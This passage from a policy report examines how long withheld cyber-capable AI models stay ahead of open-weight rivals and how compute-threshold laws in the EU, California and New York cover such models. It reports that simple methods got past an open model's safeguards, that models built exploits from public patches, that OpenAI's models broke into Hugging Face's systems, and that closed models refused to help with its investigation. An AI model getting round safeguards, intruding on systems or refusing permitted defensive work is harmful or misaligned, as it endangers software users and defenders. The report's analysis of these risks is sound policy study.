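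Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a less favorable result for GLM-5.3. On Epoch's index of cyber ability, the model, announced in August, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier, in January or February. That was before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Nearly five months is therefore a low estimate of the protection period, and it applies if similar success at finding and exploiting individual flaws is enough. By Epoch's broader measure, GLM-5.3 did not end the period.

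### How researchers measure the lag

AISI and Epoch both estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones by comparing dates:

lag = t(open) − t(closed, s)

Here s is the open model's score, t(open) is that model's release date, and t(closed, s) is the date when a closed model first reached about the same score.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at 70 security exercises. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", a test network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks. For most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six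 to ten months. CAISI independently judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI's general estimate uses its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of tests of many kinds of ability into one score. In May, Epoch reported that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The lag of any single model is very uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, from 148.4 to 159.3, is wider than the eight-point gap.

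Neither estimate could predict when someone would match Mythos Preview. Both describe how quickly open developers caught up with earlier models, and AISI warned that its figures did not show whether open developers would repeat the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An average over all abilities is an even weaker guide to a single ability such as security, since a developer may care more about writing or mathematics. The measured lag also includes the time a company spends deciding whether to publish, which ability tests cannot forecast.

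If one accepts Anthropic's comparison, the wait for GLM-5.3 fell within AISI's range of four to seven months. Nobody could have predicted that with confidence, since even Z.ai reports that the model's cyber ability developed faster than the company expected.

### Did small models already have the ability?

Soon after the April announcement, the security company AISLE claimed that small open models could find some of the flaws Mythos Preview had found when shown the relevant code. If these models could do the same work as Mythos Preview, Anthropic was withholding a capability the public already had.

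The condition about the relevant code matters a great deal because finding that code is most of the work. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed. A small model recognises the flaw 90% of the time but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound functions. It looks excellent if it is shown only the flawed function. If it has to search the whole program, it also raises about 500 false alarms, and a person or a better model must check them all. The numbers are invented, but any test that supplies the relevant code leaves out this problem. A fair comparison would give both models the whole program and count both their discoveries and their false alarms.

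AISLE's claim still matters because a flaw can be hard to recognise even when looking at the right code. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that had been there for 16 years, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. If a small model can recognise such a flaw, an attacker who has another way to narrow the search may not need a large model.

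Recognising a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. In an Anthropic test of 100 exploitation tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed at all of them, though both are much stronger than the small models in AISLE's claim. Small models may therefore have had part of the withheld ability in April, but there is little reason to think they had the rest.

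### Who could afford to end the protection period

Anthropic has not said how much compute it used to train Mythos Preview, and no reliable figure exists for any closed model of 2026. Epoch's table leaves the entry blank for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The closest comparison uses two slightly older models:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at Cottier's 2022 chip price | Epoch index |
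|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about $170 million | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | about $15 million | 148.2 |

The costs leave out idle chips, trial runs and wages. Epoch marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative and the one for Kimi K2.5 as likely. If both are right, Moonshot came close to GPT-5 within six months using about an eleventh of the compute. That is a much faster fall than the usual improvement in chips and methods would produce. GPT-5 may have needed less compute than Epoch thinks, Moonshot may have trained unusually efficiently, or it may have benefited from the answers it allegedly took from Anthropic's models.

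Spending $15 million is far beyond an individual and almost any university group, but a company with large investors can afford it. As with GPT-3, the wait for a public reproduction therefore depends on whether a company that can pay also wants to publish, and it can be short even though frontier training is expensive.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which had come out two months earlier, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to further training on top of it. The score on exploitation tests more than doubled between the two versions. The most expensive part of the work, training the base model, was therefore complete before June, and anyone could download the result. As with Alpaca, a published base model made the next step cheaper, although Z.ai's tuning must have been far more demanding than Stanford's.

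Z.ai presents openness as a benefit to defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It also reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, because closed American models had refused to help.

But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai cannot fix this weakness in copies already downloaded, and Hugging Face recorded about 410,000 downloads in one month.

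Running such a model costs little compared with training it. AISI estimated that a full attempt at "The Last Ones" would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. These are prices per attempt, not per success, and the open models did not get as far. Still, the cost of running an open model is too low to replace the barrier that training once provided.

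### What defenders did with the time

Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that people used a protection period to prepare. OpenAI had hoped researchers would use the delay in releasing GPT-2 to discuss the consequences, but the defenders in Glasswing had the withheld model itself and a specific task to use it for.

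Finding a flaw does not make anyone safer until users have installed the repair. For a flaw to be out of reach when an equivalent model becomes public, the work has to satisfy

t(find) + t(repair) + t(install) < T

where T is the protection period. The count of 10,000 covers only the first stage. Mythos Preview could speed that up enormously, but volunteers still had to check many of the reports, and hospitals and factories may leave old software running for years.

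Repairs can also help attackers until users receive them. When the developers of an open-source program publish a repair, anyone can see which code they changed. AISLE's condition then holds, because the attacker has the relevant code. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn repairs to the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In Anthropic's test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from public information about two known flaws for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a person's attention. To benefit from a protection period, developers therefore have to shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it.

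It is hard to judge how much harm the delay prevented. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. That was before "Black October", a run of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely kept to his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly period of repair.

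A wave of disclosures could mean either that attackers had found new means of attack or that defenders were finding long-standing flaws, so it doesn't clearly support either side. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since somebody must still get a victim to visit the malicious website. Another weakness of his original argument is that defenders had spent almost five months making repairs by late August, so the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release do not show what would have happened if attackers had had such a model in April.

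### GPT-6 Astra's restricted functions

OpenAI withheld part of a model instead of the whole. In September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers but reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, Axios reported that month. This let OpenAI earn money from the model's other skills while restricting the dangerous one, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5. The drawback is that every customer uses a model that has the dangerous ability, and only the safeguards prevent its use. AISI tested that ability with the safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the target, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran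 to completion and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. But a configuration error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had solved more than twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3. When the public got a rough equivalent of Mythos Preview, the best closed models were already well ahead of it.

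## Laws that count training compute, and the small results they leave out

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which AI developers have special safety duties. They want to cover the most capable models without burdening small companies and researchers. They assume, as the idea of a compute moat does, that the danger lies mainly with the few developers who can afford the largest training runs, and that governments can monitor so few.

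None of these laws requires developers to withhold a model's weights. They mainly require testing, planning and disclosure. They also push developers to guard their weights against theft, which could end a protection period suddenly.

### The European tests

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. A model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights.

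A developer above the line may contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but not by arguing that its safeguards make a capable model harmless. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for developers who want to count compute from their hardware:

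C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is each chip's top speed and U is the utilisation, as in Cottier's cost formula. An H100 has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 2,000 of them would take nearly four months to reach 10²⁵ operations. A company has to book that many chips well in advance, so it can usually tell before training starts whether it will exceed that threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure.

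A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission first proposed a different figure, based partly on several models trained with less than 10²³ FLOP. It changed the figure because universities and non-profits had trained those models purely for research, and it did not think the Act should cover such models.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can neither find nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Commission reasons that such a large change could create risks the first developer could not have foreseen. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

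The modifications in earlier cases used far less than a third of the original model's training compute. Stanford's tuning of Alpaca took 0.03% of the chip time Meta had used for the base model. Turning V3 into R1 took DeepSeek about 5% of V3's chip time, and another company doing the same with V3's public weights would also have stayed well below a third. Yet *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The one-third rule therefore spares ordinary users of open models a lot of paperwork, but it can miss a large jump in capability.

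Distillation barely registers in the European count. The European Commission does not include the compute that trained the original model. It does include the computing used to generate private training examples, even discarded ones, but this is usually small. Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot AI involved perhaps 18 billion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 3.6 × 10²² operations to write that much, or 0.4% of the 10²⁵ limit. (The trillion is only an illustration, since Anthropic has not published Claude's size.)

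### California, New York and the lost clause on distillation

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and counts later tuning as well as the original run. According to *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, every developer above the threshold must publish a basic report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and explain how they secure unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

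The revenue test exempts start-ups from the heavier duties, including a company that spends several hundred million dollars of investors' money on training before it has many customers, even if its model is as dangerous as a larger rival's.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and a substantially different one on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the second version adopts California's compute and revenue tests almost word for word. It gives developers 72 hours to report most critical incidents and exempts academic research at the state's universities.

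The amendment also removed the provision that came closest to forcing developers to withhold a model. The first version prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version requires them to describe such risks but lets them decide whether to release the model.

New York's lawmakers also dropped a clause on distilled models. An earlier State Senate text covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The frontier model itself must have used more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. The final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains only the compute test and does not mention distillation.

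The clause would not have covered Alpaca, which cost Stanford under $600, or s1, whose tuning took seven chip-hours. It was aimed at large projects, such as those Anthropic and the American agencies described in 2026, but it would have been hard to enforce even against them. The New York State Senate defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A regulator would have had to establish which model had supplied the answers, how large it was and how much it had contributed to the copy. The three agencies' muddled list of DeepSeek's sources suggests how hard this can be. Still, without the clause, a developer can use a covered model's answers to build a cheaper one that New York's law does not cover.

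### Where the cases fall on the scale

The table lists, in order, the legal thresholds and several models from earlier cases. Its cost estimates use Cottier's 2022 chip price and exclude idle time and trial runs.

| Legal line or model | Training compute (FLOP) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| EU line for general-purpose models | 10²³ | $260,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ | $820,000 |
| Evo 2 (2025) | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | $6 million |
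| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $15 million |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | $26 million |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $170 million |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | $260 million |

GPT-3, which OpenAI once thought too risky to hand over, used about a thirtieth of the compute that now triggers Europe's presumption. GPT-5 is above the European threshold but would be below the American one if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right. Kimi K2.5 is below both, even though it scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index of general capability. The Commission would have to use its power of designation to treat the two models alike.

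### A lower line for biology

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, set reporting thresholds that depended on a model's training data. Companies had to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with their safety tests and their measures to protect the weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

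The lower threshold reflected the possibility that a specialised model could be dangerous with far less compute than language models use. Arc announced Evo 2 the month after the revocation. Its training compute was 22 times the biological threshold, but only about a fortieth of the general one. The current European and Californian laws have no equivalent threshold for biology. They also define the models they cover by how general they are, so a DNA model might not be covered even if it used much more compute.

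Even this exception did not depend on which organisms' data a model was trained on, a gap that controls on hazardous data could fill. It also would not have covered the toxic molecule generator that ran on a 2015 Mac. A computer performing a trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²³ operations.

### The case for concentrating restraint at the frontier

If researchers and governments can persuade developers to withhold only a few results, they have three reasons to focus on the most expensive models.

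Withholding should last longer there, because fewer people can afford to repeat the training. A public copy of GPT-3 took about four times as long to appear as one of GPT-2. Recent cases are weaker evidence for this, because companies with enough money published rivals to o1 and Mythos Preview within five months.

A high compute threshold reduces the number of developers who have to agree. A government can probably find every company capable of a run costing $260 million, whereas nobody could have talked to every graduate student able to retrain GPT-2. But this advantage shrinks if the threshold stays fixed as more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast, gives median estimates of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. One developer may account for several of these models, so an agreement would need fewer parties than these figures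 suggest.

Leaving small results out of these laws also does less harm to open science. Most academic work uses far less compute than any legal threshold for systemic or catastrophic risk, so researchers can go on sharing code, data and small models. Asking them to withhold such results would impede thousands of projects. Withholding large models also hinders outside scientists, as Meta and BigScience complained in the case of GPT-3.

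Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defend compute thresholds on more practical grounds. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute tends to rise with capability, so a developer that uses less of it to avoid the rules will usually end up with a weaker model. It also rises with the cost of development, so the burden of regulation falls on companies that can afford it.

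They want regulators to use the threshold only as a first filter. Crossing it should prompt a notification and a closer look, and tests of the model's abilities should then determine which precautions it needs. They would allow some precautions from the start, provided the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. Under this approach, a harmless model that crossed the threshold would lead to some wasted effort but would not be banned.

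### Does hazard follow compute?

In 2024 the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", in a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised real problems but overlooked the limited purpose of thresholds. They accept that a model trained with little compute can be dangerous, and think other laws should deal with some of those cases.

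Both positions are partly right, because they concern different mistakes. If a first filter catches too many models, later tests will clear the harmless ones, but a model it misses may never be tested. The molecule generator and Evo 2 are examples of such misses, and better tests of the models above the compute threshold would not have helped with either. Heim and Koessler's answer therefore depends on whether the other laws exist. Urbina and his co-authors found few checks on companies that make chemicals to order, so the answer was weak in that field.

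Later writers have mostly defended thresholds as the best tool for the moment. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that they may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well themselves. It says that rules restricting what a company may do with a model need careful cost-benefit analysis, while the main risk of rules that merely require registration is unnecessary paperwork. This argument suits the American state laws, which mostly require disclosure, but it would be a poor defence of a law that forced developers to withhold every model above a compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise supports using compute as an easy, imperfect way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, and recommends closing the gaps in how laws count it.

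One gap is the computing a model uses after training. o1's accuracy rose as OpenAI gave it more time to reason, but that extra reasoning does not add to its training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a legal threshold could perform like one above it if its users spent enough on running it. However, a model of GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual computing might not be able to use most of it well. A law that tried to count this computing would have to treat the same weights differently depending on who was using them and how much they spent, which the developer of a downloadable model would not know.

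### Moving the line

As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold will gradually miss more capable models. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold each year, about the middle of published estimates, matching a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations will take only 10²⁵ in about two years and little more than 10²³ in six. Lowering the threshold would keep such models covered, but it would also cover many more developers, most of whom would have nothing dangerous. Heim and Koessler therefore see reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold.

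*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the limits. The European Commission can already change the EU threshold without a new law, and it expects the standard for systemic risk to move as the best models improve. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year so that "frontier model" keeps referring to models at the frontier.

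If officials keep raising the compute threshold to keep pace with the frontier, a capability that worried them in 2026 will eventually be available in cheaper models that the law no longer covers. California's legislature foresaw part of this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation.

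A better arrangement would separate the two purposes. One compute threshold could move with the frontier, to give officials early notice of abilities nobody has seen before. A second test could check for particular known dangers, such as the ability to take over a company network, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Regulators would need reliable tests for each danger and a way to find the models to test, and compute was an attractive measure because this is difficult.

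### Who gains from restraint

Focusing restraint on the most powerful models leaves those models with the companies rich enough to train them. These companies can use a withheld model themselves, sell access to it, and choose which outsiders get it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Both safety and commercial reasons can lead a company to withhold a model, and outsiders often cannot tell which mattered more.

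The disclosure laws reduce this problem a little by putting most of the burden on the largest companies and making them explain what they are doing, but they do not give anyone else access. SB 53 also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could help researchers who cannot pay for large experiments. A cluster big enough to train a rival to the best commercial models would cost far more than states usually give such projects, and its managers would face the same choice about whether to publish the weights.

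The objection is strongest when the developer alone decides what to withhold, from whom and for how long. An outside body could check the developer's reasons and set an end date, much as IBBIS can declassify the protein-design files once the danger has fallen. The companies would keep their advantage for a time, but would have to justify it to someone with no stake in their profits.

### What is left for conferences and authors

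Small results usually don't reach a regulator. The most likely outside check is the ethics review at a scientific conference. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asked authors in 2020 to discuss the wider effects of their work, and moved these questions into a checklist in 2021. Reviewers can refer a worrying paper to ethics reviewers, who advise the organisers. The organisers may ask for changes or, in a serious case, reject the paper.

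This kind of review is a reasonable way to catch careless uses of personal data or an undisclosed risk, but it comes too late for a result that is dangerous because others can repeat it. By the time reviewers see the paper, the researchers have done the experiment and may already have posted a draft online. If the paper is rejected, they can still publish it elsewhere. Somebody like the Reddit user who made the first deepfakes has no reason to submit a paper at all.

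Authors therefore make the most important decisions themselves, often before anyone outside their group knows about the work. Some have done this well. Horvitz's team, for example, told DNA companies about the weakness in their screening long before it told the public. Ekins and Urbina began to worry about the ethics of their experiment only after they had run it. Consulting an expert in confidence beforehand would have helped them more than a conference review afterwards. University ethics boards review research before it begins, but they mainly protect human participants, and designing molecules on an old computer involves none.
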